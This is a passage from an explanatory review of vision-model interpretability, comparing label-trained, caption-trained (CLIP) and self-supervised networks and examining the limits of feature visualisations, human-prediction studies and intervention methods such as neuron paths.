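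Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared a label-trained ViT, DINOv2 and the caption-trained SigLIP. They used three kinds of autoencoder and measured how interpretable the latents are with the similarity score described above and a prediction score. For the prediction score, a language model uses captions of image patches to infer what activates a latent, then predicts the latent's response to patches from other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The table gives averages over three image collections.

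| Autoencoder | Score (higher is better) | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Prediction | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Basic | Similarity | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Keeps the largest latents | Prediction | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Keeps the largest latents | Similarity | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Adds latents one by one | Prediction | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Adds latents one by one | Similarity | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

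The label-trained network always ranks first on the similarity score, and SigLIP always ranks last. SigLIP ranks first on the prediction score with the basic autoencoder, but last with the one that adds latents one by one. The choice of score and autoencoder can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether training on captions gives more interpretable latents. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough to verify that a latent is interpretable.

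A survey of 16 people gives the prediction score some support. The language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the survey covered only two latents, for branches and water. The comparison used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

For concepts, the captions are a more serious limitation. The researchers divided each image into 16 patches and told the captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each one. A latent for wet, rippled surfaces can score well with such captions, but a latent for music would be at a disadvantage because the language model would have to recognise the common theme from descriptions such as "a black circle with fine grooves".

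## Whether the differences come from language or from data

The CLIP models and label-trained transformers compared so far were trained on different images. A CLIP unit for music could therefore come from the captions, or from training images that include more concerts and album covers than ImageNet does. OpenAI's CLIP also had 400 million training images, against ImageNet's 1.28 million. Radford and colleagues trained it for 32 passes over that collection, so it processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats.

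To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to train two networks of the same design on the same images for the same number of steps, one to predict labels and the other to match captions. The two would still differ in their loss functions, so researchers would also need a third network, trained with CLIP's loss on captions that contain only the class name, to measure how much of any difference comes from the loss.

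### Comparisons with different training images

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared label-trained models with CLIP models of the same size, using both a ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network. When an image combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, the CLIP models followed the shape more often than the label-trained ones. They also did better on drawings and artistic renditions, while the label-trained models did better on most other variants of ImageNet. But the label-trained models were trained on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet, and the CLIP models on LAION-400M. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this difference.

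They also found that CLIP makes fewer mistakes on difficult photographs, such as those of objects with an unusual texture, relative to its overall accuracy. They measured this with an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on the difficult photographs}}{1-\text{accuracy on all photographs}}$$

The CLIP transformer classifies 67.0% of all photographs correctly, so its ratio can't exceed 1/0.33, or 3.0. The label-trained transformer classifies 85.5% correctly, so its ratio can be as high as 6.9. CLIP's ratios may therefore be lower partly because it makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

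*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) compared ViT-B/16 networks trained in six ways. In the later layers of the label-trained network and CLIP, attention concentrated on a few scattered positions with no apparent connection to the objects, whereas in DINO it centred on the objects. The label-trained network shows the scattered pattern despite training on different images from CLIP, so captions aren't necessary for it. The common cause may be that both networks' losses depend on a single vector for the whole image.

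The patch tokens of the same two networks had little in common at the last layer. The captions could have caused this, but so could the training images, which also differed. Both losses also affect the patch tokens only indirectly, so two networks could solve their tasks equally well and still have different patch tokens.

### How many bits a target carries

The number of possible answers limits how much information a training target can carry. If there are K possible answers, the information H in the right one, averaged over the training examples, is at most log<sub>2</sub> K bits:

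$$H\le\log_2 K,\qquad \log_2 1000\approx 10,\qquad \log_2 32{,}768=15$$

An ImageNet label provides at most about 10 bits of information, and identifying the right caption in a CLIP batch provides at most 15. Over one pass through the training data, the total is at most 13 million bits for ImageNet and 6 billion for CLIP, about 470 times as many. CLIP's larger number of images accounts for a factor of about 310, and its richer target for a factor of only 1.5.

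This seems to favour data as the explanation, but the calculation doesn't show what the bits describe. The 15 bits that pick out a caption may include the colour of a stop sign, which the 10 bits that separate 1,000 kinds of thing needn't. Training as a whole can also provide more than 15 bits per image, because each image is compared with different captions on each pass.

The actual amount of information can also be well below the limit. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, note that a batch of 1,024 ImageNet photographs covers only about 600 classes. If the captions contain only class names, the correct caption carries at most 9.2 bits, slightly less than the maximum for an ordinary label. The limit applies only to the targets, not to the features.

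### Labels and captions for the same photographs

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) came close to the ideal experiment in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, though with a convolutional network. They recovered the original Flickr title, description and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, which let them train the same ResNet-50 on either labels or captions. They also tried template captions such as "A photo of a payphone", which add no information beyond the class name.

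| Training target | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Class labels | 48.7% |
| Template captions | 50.5% |
| Template followed by the Flickr text | 34.7% |
| Flickr title, description and tags | 31.5% |
| Flickr title only | 26.2% |

With template captions, CLIP's loss did about as well as ordinary classification, so the poor results with Flickr text must come from the text rather than the loss. The text contains the class name for 94% of the photographs, but often among many words that have little to do with the object. The test also favours labels, because it covers only the 1,000 labelled classes. It doesn't measure whether a network has learned from the Flickr text to recognise other things, such as rain or a wedding.

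Whether labels or captions work better also depends on the data. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on 124,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and it reached 80.1% accuracy with labels and 57.4% with captions. They then added about 4 million Flickr photographs, which they labelled by searching the captions for class names. Accuracy fell to 55.3% with labels and rose to 69.8% with captions. Most of the added labels were for classes outside the test, and searching for words also produces wrong labels. Training on captions seems to work better than training on labels when the collection is large and messy, as CLIP's was.

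In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s on the roughly 120,000 photographs in COCO, each of which has object labels and five human-written captions. To test the features beyond the training classes, they used linear probes on 12 other image collections, including aircraft, food and textures. For comparison, they also trained a network with SimCLR, which uses a loss similar to CLIP's but matches each image with an altered copy of itself instead of a caption.

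| Training on COCO photographs | Accuracy on COCO objects | Average on 12 other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 90.6% | 47.2% |
| SimCLR, images only | 89.0% | 56.0% |
| CLIP, one caption per image | 88.4% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, synthetic captions made from all the object labels | 88.8% | 59.2% |
| CLIP, sampling from five captions per image | 89.8% | 61.3% |

Training on captions beats training on labels by 10 to 14 points on the other collections. Synthetic captions that contain only what the object labels already specify also beat ordinary label training, by 12 points, and the five human captions gained only about another 2 points over the best synthetic ones. Most of the gap must therefore come from how training uses the information rather than from extra information in the captions. Possible causes include the loss and the amount of tuning, since Santurkar and colleagues report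 extensive tuning for CLIP and SimCLR but not for the label-trained network.

The training methods also differ in that an ImageNet classifier always chooses among all 1,000 classes, while CLIP chooses among the captions in the current batch. Wen and colleagues imitated this in label training by giving the network a random subset of classes at each step. This made its predictions much less biased towards common classes, bringing the bias down to about the level of a CLIP model trained on template captions, so CLIP's lower bias doesn't require language.

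Experiments that keep the captions but change the loss also indicate that a network can learn from language without CLIP's loss, although the choice of loss affects how quickly it learns. Radford and colleagues found that a network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times faster when it predicted which words a caption contains than when it wrote out the caption. Replacing this prediction with CLIP's matching task made learning another four times faster. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, nevertheless report strong results from using the words of captions as class labels, without a text encoder.

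### Better captions for the same images

The most direct evidence that captions matter comes from changing them while keeping the photographs. Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP on 100,000 images from each of three collections. COCO's captions describe what the image shows. Conceptual Captions uses text from web pages, which is less descriptive, and the Flickr titles in YFCC often add information that isn't visible. One image-caption pair from COCO was about as useful for training as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. When they replaced the captions in the other two collections with descriptions from a captioning model, CLIP trained on them did as well as CLIP trained on COCO.

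Weak captions can even make features less useful. CLIP's features were less useful than SimCLR's when training used fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC. Above these sizes CLIP did better, and SimCLR didn't catch up when given more images.

Captions may also help a network to keep differences within a class, such as that between a red and a green street sign. Wen and colleagues measured such differences with

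$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

C is the number of classes, Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance of the features within classes, and Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance of the class averages. The plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. NC1 approaches 0 when all photographs of a class have nearly the same vector.

A ResNet-50 trained to match captions kept more variation within classes than a label-trained one, provided that it used OpenAI's pretrained text encoder with its weights frozen. Label training didn't have this effect even when the class vectors came from the same encoder, so the more varied captions probably made the difference. However, that encoder had already learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs. When Wen and colleagues let its weights change during training, the ResNet was likely to lose the extra variation.

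### A vision transformer tuned on labels or captions

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) compared training a ViT-B/16 on labels with training it on captions. They trained one copy to name the species in photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and another to give a frozen language model the information it needed to caption the same photographs. They then trained both copies to name the species, for another five passes through the data. The two copies reached similar accuracies, 85.7% for the one first trained on labels and 84.7% for the one first trained on captions.

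The researchers then made saliency maps, which estimate how much each patch contributes to the answer. The background received 68.5% of the total after label training and 61.4% after caption training, possibly because the bird captions leave it out. The background's share was also lower after caption training in a second experiment, on cats and dogs, falling from 52.8% to 47.9% even though those captions did describe the surroundings.

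Covering the patches with the highest saliency reduced the caption-tuned network's confidence faster, and so did covering the patches with the lowest saliency. Kibria and Lafond take the first result as a sign that the network relies more on a few meaningful regions, but it may just be more sensitive to covered patches of any kind.

Both copies started from weights trained on ImageNet labels, so the experiment tests what a short period of captioning adds to a label-trained transformer. It doesn't show what a transformer would learn from captions alone, and it doesn't examine single units. So the reported units for music and death still lack a matched comparison.

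### CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO ViT-B/16s from scratch for 20 epochs on the same 10 million web images, giving captions only to CLIP. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on these matched networks and on the original CLIP and DINO, which were trained on very different datasets.

| Test | Original CLIP / DINO | Matched CLIP / DINO |
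|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5% / 76.1% | 65.8% / 66.4% |
| Car models | 80.8% / 61.2% | 74.7% / 54.1% |
| Bird species | 74.9% / 71.0% | 52.3% / 43.0% |
| Flower species | 89.7% / 83.2% | 78.7% / 80.7% |

On ImageNet and on flowers, CLIP's lead disappeared once the models were trained on the same images, so it probably came from the data. On car models, CLIP's lead stayed at about 20 points, and on birds it grew. The car and bird results strongly favour language supervision. A caption may name the make of a car, whereas training DINO to match two crops of the same photograph does little to help it separate similar cars. The flower result shows that captions don't help with every fine distinction, perhaps because colour and shape are enough to tell many flowers apart.

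Liu and colleagues then joined each encoder to the language model Vicuna and tested the combined models on questions about images. The model with CLIP answered 47.5% of questions about written text correctly, compared with 40.0% for the model with DINO. The two were almost equal on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. With another language model, Qwen2, the scores on written text were closer, at 51.4% with CLIP and 47.6% with DINO, but CLIP led by 3.9 points on general questions. The size of CLIP's advantage therefore depends partly on the language model.

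The researchers selected image pairs on which CLIP and DINO disagree, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for one encoder and below 0.5 for the other. In these pairs, CLIP tends to group images by object or written word, and DINO by colour or style. Such extreme cases don't show how common the differences are, so the researchers also made two small test sets.

The first set contained images of different letters and digits. Their average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. The second set contained simple patterns such as grids and dots. Their average similarity was 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO, a difference too small to be good evidence that DINO is more sensitive to patterns.

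These results show that captions add something that DINO's training doesn't extract from the same 10 million images. They don't show whether training on captions differs from training on labels, because DINO uses no labels. A network trained on labels for car models might match or beat CLIP on cars.

### Learning to read without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the best case that the differences come from data. They trained DINOv2, which uses no captions, and CLIP on the same 2 billion web images, with encoders of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then joined each encoder to the same language model and tested the combined model on 16 sets of questions about images.

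CLIP's results largely stopped improving above 3 billion parameters, while DINOv2's kept rising and overtook CLIP's average at 5 billion. Santurkar and colleagues had concluded from collections of up to 2 million images that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. With a thousand times as many images and much larger networks, that conclusion no longer held for answering questions. The choice of images also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet instead, it did worse on the questions and didn't improve with size.

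Web images often contain writing, so a network might learn to read by training on images alone. To test this, the researchers made two subsets of the collection. One contained every image with any text, about half of the collection, and the other contained the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents. They trained a DINOv2 encoder with 2 billion parameters on each subset, repeating images so that every network processed 2 billion images in total.

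| Encoder and training images | Average, all questions | Text and charts | ChartQA (charts) | OCRBench (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| DINOv2, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| DINOv2, images with text | 53.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| DINOv2, charts and documents | 53.7 | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

The encoder trained on charts and documents without any captions beat CLIP by 4.3 points on text and charts, so captions are not necessary for this ability. But Fan and colleagues didn't train CLIP on the selected images, which might have improved it as well. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where CLIP leads by 9.3 points on text and charts. This agrees with the smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues. CLIP also kept its lead on OCRBench after the selection, because the caption-free encoder gained most on charts.

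### Robustness, and how captions select images

Data also explain much of CLIP's robustness, meaning how well it copes with unfamiliar kinds of images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP loses 6. Fang and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

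The function β gives the accuracy on the new images expected of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as the model being tested. This separates robustness from general accuracy. Models trained on the labels of 463,622 photographs had roughly the same effective robustness as models trained on the captions of the same photographs, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

They also trained a ViT-B/16 on the 15 million images of YFCC with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on less familiar images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Class names found by a simple text search therefore worked nearly as well as full captions.

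Fang and colleagues concluded that robustness depends almost entirely on the training images. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues kept CLIP's training method and varied the data instead, using six different sources, and found that performance varied substantially between them. Feuer and colleagues found that the training method mattered more than Fang's team had concluded. On images from LAION, training on labels made from class names in the captions sometimes produced more robust networks than CLIP's method did, but on YFCC it always produced less robust ones. If only the images mattered, the two methods would produce equally robust networks on each collection.

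Language can also influence a network through the choice of its training images. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's images using text queries, which brought in many things that ImageNet's classes leave out. Fan and colleagues took their 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, whose creators also used captions to select images and balance the concepts in them. A vision-language model then picked out the charts and documents. DINOv2 never received a caption in these experiments, but it learned from images that people had selected using language. Training it on billions of images chosen without any text would show how much that selection contributed.

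## Why a visualisation does not by itself explain a decision

Inferring how a network made a decision from a picture of its features requires assumptions, which depend on how the picture was made. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a street sign, and a picture made from the network shows a red octagon. Concluding that the network recognised the sign by its colour and shape relies on such assumptions.

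Red in a reconstruction helps explain a decision only if it comes from the features rather than the image prior and the rest of the network uses it. The prior may have supplied the red in DETR reconstructions of the green stop sign. A synthesised image that excites a unit helps explain a decision only if the unit also responds to red octagons in ordinary photographs and its value affects the class score. Even an entirely accurate picture can fail to explain a decision, because the network may not use what the picture shows.

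### Recoverable information may have no effect

Suppose the last layer of a network describes a sign with two numbers, s for its shape and c for its colour, and computes the score for "street sign" as

$$y = w\cdot h = 1\cdot s + 0\cdot c, \qquad h=(s,c),\quad w=(1,0)$$

A decoder that copies the second number recovers the colour perfectly, and so does a linear probe with the weights (0, 1). But y is the same for a red sign and a green one, so the colour has no effect on the score. A researcher fitted the probe's weights to read the colour, so they provide no information about the weights the network uses.

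The classification head of ViT-B/16 leaves plenty of room for such unused information. If h is the final CLS vector, and w<sub>a</sub> and w<sub>b</sub> are the head's weights for two classes, the difference between their scores is

$$y_a-y_b=(w_a-w_b)\cdot h+\text{constant}$$

Only the vector's position along the direction w<sub>a</sub> − w<sub>b</sub> affects the difference between the two scores. The vector has 768 dimensions, so it can move in 767 perpendicular directions without changing that difference, whereas a decoder can use all 768. A direction that doesn't help to choose between a street sign and a traffic light may still separate lemons from oranges, so whether a network uses colour depends on which classes it is choosing between.

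A network can also use information that a reconstruction misses. Suppose the features are (s, 0.01c), where s represents shape and c colour, and the weights are (1, 100). The score is then s + c. If s and c vary equally, colour affects the score as much as shape does, but accounts for only about one ten-thousandth of the variance in the features. An inverse module trained on squared error could therefore miss colour, as may have happened with DETR. ViT-B/16 lost accuracy in the recolouring test, which is better evidence than its reconstructions that it uses colour, because the test measured the network's output.

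### Very different units can have the same maximum

Let x measure how red a sign is, from 0 to 1. Suppose one unit has the value x and another x<sup>20</sup>. Both rise from 0 at x = 0 to their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so activation maximisation would produce the same fully red sign for both. For a slightly faded sign with x = 0.9, however, the first unit has the value 0.90 and the second only 0.12.

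When a unit responds to two properties, the picture may not show which of them matters more. Let a measure redness and b how octagonal the sign is, and compare the units

$$f=0.9a+0.1b,\qquad g=0.1a+0.9b$$

Units f and g both reach their maximum for a red octagon and their minimum for an input that is neither red nor octagonal. For a green octagon, f is 0.1 and g is 0.9. f depends mainly on colour and g mainly on shape, but their pictures are identical.

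In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that a unit's maximum can guarantee little. They define a visualisation of a unit f as the image that excites it least, the image that excites it most, and its values for both.

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

A decoder D is any rule that turns this information into a prediction of the unit's response to every possible image. The simplest rule always predicts the midpoint between f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem covers several classes of function, including neural networks. For every decoder D and every function f in such a class, the class contains another function f′ with the same visualisation, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

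$$\sup_x\,\bigl|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

So no decoder can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than the midpoint rule, which ignores the pictures. For example, the functions x<sup>20</sup> and 1 − (1 − x)<sup>20</sup> both rise from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.000001 and the second about 0.999999. A decoder receives the same four pieces of information for both, so it must make the same prediction and be wrong by almost half the range for at least one of them.

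A second theorem gives a similar result for an easier task, predicting only whether the response to an image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table summarises the results of Geirhos and colleagues. "Yes" means the visualisation guarantees a reliable prediction.

| What is known about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
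| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its error on data | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never changes direction) | No | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
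| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The linear, two-input units f and g above are enough to rule out a guarantee. A small rate L helps because images similar to the best one must then excite the unit almost as much, but it helps little for vision networks whose responses change sharply with small changes to the pixels.

The theorems concern guarantees, so they don't show that pictures mislead about most units in trained networks. The function f′ might be one that ordinary training on photographs rarely produces. The theorems also assume that the user knows only the two extremes. Someone who records a unit's responses to thousands of photographs has much more information.

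The image researchers show may not be the one with the highest response. Bladon and Bent repeated their search for images that excite the model of a face-selective brain area, and the image with the highest predicted response wasn't clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by eye, which gives clearer pictures but lets the researchers' expectations influence which picture represents the area.

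Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead, while barely changing how it classifies ordinary photographs.

### Pictures and photographs excite different units on the way to a class

Even without tampering, a synthesised image may raise a class score in a different way than a photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an ordinary Inception v1, the convolutional network used in much of the early work on activation maximisation. They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to.

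For each earlier layer, they compared the activations caused by two images, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is high when the same units are among the most active for both images. They calculated the average correlation between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between the synthesised image for a class and photographs of that class. They then rescaled the last of these:

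$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{picture, same class}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The similarity is 1 if a synthesised image of a cat activates a layer as a photograph of a cat does, and 0 if its activations are no closer to those of cat photographs than an aeroplane photograph's are. The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result.

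Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthesised cat can have strange colours and textures and still have a cat's ears. Two photographs of cats may also differ in their edges and colours nearly as much as a cat and an aeroplane do, which would make the rescaled value less reliable in those layers. The difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because earlier work had described their units as responding to parts of objects. If the network detected ears and paws in the synthesised cat, the image should activate some of the same units as a photograph of a real cat.

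The rise in the last third is less reassuring than it looks, because the search maximises a unit in the last layer and so pushes the layers just before it into a state that produces a high score. Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary, but not sufficient, for a method to be trustworthy.

No one appears to have published the same check for a vision transformer. It would be easy to run, and the result could differ because every block of a ViT adds to its tokens instead of replacing them. Some evidence already suggests that synthesised images are unusual inputs for transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced MACO, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the older Fourier method to make ten pictures from a ViT for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the pictures contained far more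 fine detail than photographs do. The team didn't find this excess in pictures made from older convolutional networks such as VGG.

A clear picture of one part of a transformer also may not show what that part adds. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a method called Diffusion Lens, in which an image generator turns internal vectors into pictures, to study a large CLIP encoder with 48 blocks. Pictures made from the tokens as a whole began to resemble the input photograph around layer 30. Many pictures made from single attention heads and feed-forward layers looked alike, differed from the photograph and didn't consistently match the picture of the tokens to which those parts contribute. One head in the last block did produce a snake-like picture that made sense. The test used only eight photographs.

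### What people can predict from the pictures

A visualisation might still help people in practice, even if it guarantees nothing. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units from Inception v1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw 18 example images, either synthesised images or real photographs, and chose which of two new photographs excites a unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues later used the same task to compare nine networks.

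In the first experiment, with ten people, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Synthesised images therefore helped a lot, but led to more than twice as many errors as photographs. With photographs, participants also felt more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

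In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When they saw only one image that strongly excited the unit, as in many publications, the figures fell to about 65% and 73%. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so the choice of units doesn't explain the weak results.

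The test may favour photographs, because the examples and the test images come from the same collection. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs also show noses, fur and lawns. A participant could then pick the right test image by looking for a dog, without knowing that the eyes matter. Advocates of synthesised images argue that these images isolate the cause better, because nothing pushes the search to add a lawn unless the lawn excites the unit.

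In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the unit's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excites the unit more, which they could do reliably only if they knew which part of the photograph the unit responds to.

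The table gives the results for people recruited online, 50 for each kind of example. All the examples came from Inception v1.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Synthesised images raised scores only from 60% to about 67%, and photographs helped just as much. A rule that ignores the unit and chooses the photograph whose main object is less covered scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, the squares had a fixed size, so they may often have covered more or less than the part that mattered.

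Zimmermann and colleagues later compared nine networks and found that synthesised images were more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one. None of these experiments used synthesised images from transformers, so they don't measure how well such images help people understand a ViT.

All these experiments test what excites a unit. Someone who could predict a unit's response to every photograph still wouldn't know whether the unit affects the network's decision.

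### Exploration, real photographs and better pictures

The pictures are still useful for forming hypotheses, even ones that turn out to be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. A researcher who sees a picture of tombstones might guess that the unit responds to morbid subjects, and can then look for photographs that would disprove the guess.

They also advise researchers to show real photographs alongside synthesised images, to guard against synthesised images that resemble no photograph. However, in the test with covered photographs, a mixture of both did no better than either kind alone. Both kinds may fail on the same units, such as those that respond to several unrelated things.

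Better visualisation methods don't fix this problem, because even a clearer picture doesn't measure whether a unit affects the decision. MACO can hide areas of the picture that had little influence on the unit during the search, and VITAL gives clearer pictures by matching the features of real photographs. The theorems about maxima don't apply directly to VITAL, since it no longer looks for a maximum, but its pictures still don't show whether the model uses the unit to decide.

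*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds directly to the Inception check. Its search starts from a real photograph x<sub>0</sub> instead of noise and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen unit or class, while a penalty keeps the features at an earlier layer ℓ close to those of the photograph:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; f(x)-\lambda\,\lVert \Phi_\ell(x)-\Phi_\ell(x_0)\rVert$$

The search also makes the same random changes to both images at each step. With a suitable λ, the intermediate-layer activations of the resulting images of a class were more similar to those of photographs of that class than the photographs' activations were to one another. With λ = 0, the activations drifted away from natural ones. Good results on this check are partly due to the penalty, which favours natural activations. But the check still shows that a search can exaggerate a feature while staying within the range of activations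 that photographs produce.

Starting from a photograph also lets researchers ask what excites a unit in that particular image, but the resulting picture can again mislead. When the search raised the score for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it drew parts of a bus, although the network hadn't associated anything in the photograph with buses. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that shows only the areas that already contributed to the score in the original photograph.

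*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different approach, which searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image without changing an output unit's response. For the earlier units f and g, such a search could show that one of them responds just as strongly to a green sign. In a ViT, images that maximised the difference in pixels were much harder to interpret than images that maximised the difference in middle or late layers.

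### Removing features and measuring the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher can change the feature inside the network, let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the output. If m is the class score, h the features and r the replacement for feature j, the effect is

$$\Delta_j=m(h_1,\ldots,h_j,\ldots,h_n)-m(h_1,\ldots,r,\ldots,h_n)$$

In the first example, with the weights (1, 0), replacing the colour has exactly zero effect, no matter how well a decoder can read it. Ghiasi and colleagues did this kind of intervention on a whole stream of information when they cut the CLS token off from the patches.

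Interventions can also mislead. If a score is the larger of two features and both equal 1, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the score to 0. An effect of 0 for a single feature can therefore mean that another feature compensates for its removal. The replacement value r also matters. If a feature is normally close to 5, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and any drop in the score may come from that unusual input. Many researchers use the feature's average or median instead.

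### One unit in every block

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, changed one feed-forward unit in each block of a ViT. They call this set of units a neuron path. In ViT-B/16, a path contains 12 of the 36,864 feed-forward units, or 0.03%.

To find the path for an image, they scale the chosen units together from zero to their actual values and track how strongly the probability F of the correct class reacts. If u<sub>n</sub> is the actual value of the unit in block n, the score for a path through N blocks is

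$$\mathrm{JAS}=\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}u_n\Big)\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha u_1,\ldots,\alpha u_N)}{\partial u_l}\,d\alpha$$

They estimate the integral in 20 steps. The search tries every unit in the first block and keeps the one with the highest score. It then adds the unit from the next block that most raises the joint score, and repeats this through the last block.

The score is calculated, not measured as an effect. Its formula multiplies each unit's value by the other units' gradients as well as its own, so the result needn't equal any change in probability. The average score for ViT-L/32 was 1.01, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues zeroed or doubled the values of the units on each path, and did the same with the most active unit in each block. The table gives the resulting changes in ImageNet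 accuracy. MAE-B/16 is a masked autoencoder that was later trained on labels and has almost the same structure as ViT-B/16.

| Units changed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active units set to zero | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Neuron path set to zero | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |
| Most active units doubled | −0.33% | −0.45% | −0.86% | −1.00% |
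| Neuron path doubled | +2.04% | +3.06% | +5.02% | +7.28% |

In the three ViTs trained on labels from the start, removing the most active unit in every block made almost no difference. A strong response is therefore poor evidence that a unit matters to the decision. This is a problem for any explanation that starts from the most active units and shows what activates them.

The search for a path uses the correct class of each image, so it favours units that push the network towards the right answer. The gains from doubling don't offer a way to improve the classifier, because someone who doesn't know the correct class couldn't choose these units in the same way.

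Paths for images of the same class often shared units, and similar classes tended to have similar paths. Wang and colleagues then kept only the most frequent path units for each class and set random portions of the others to zero. Accuracy held up well and was best when they kept five units per layer. They concluded that most units are redundant. However, if they kept a different set of units for the images of each class, as their description suggests, the choice of units could itself have helped the network pick the correct class.

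### Tracing a decision through latents

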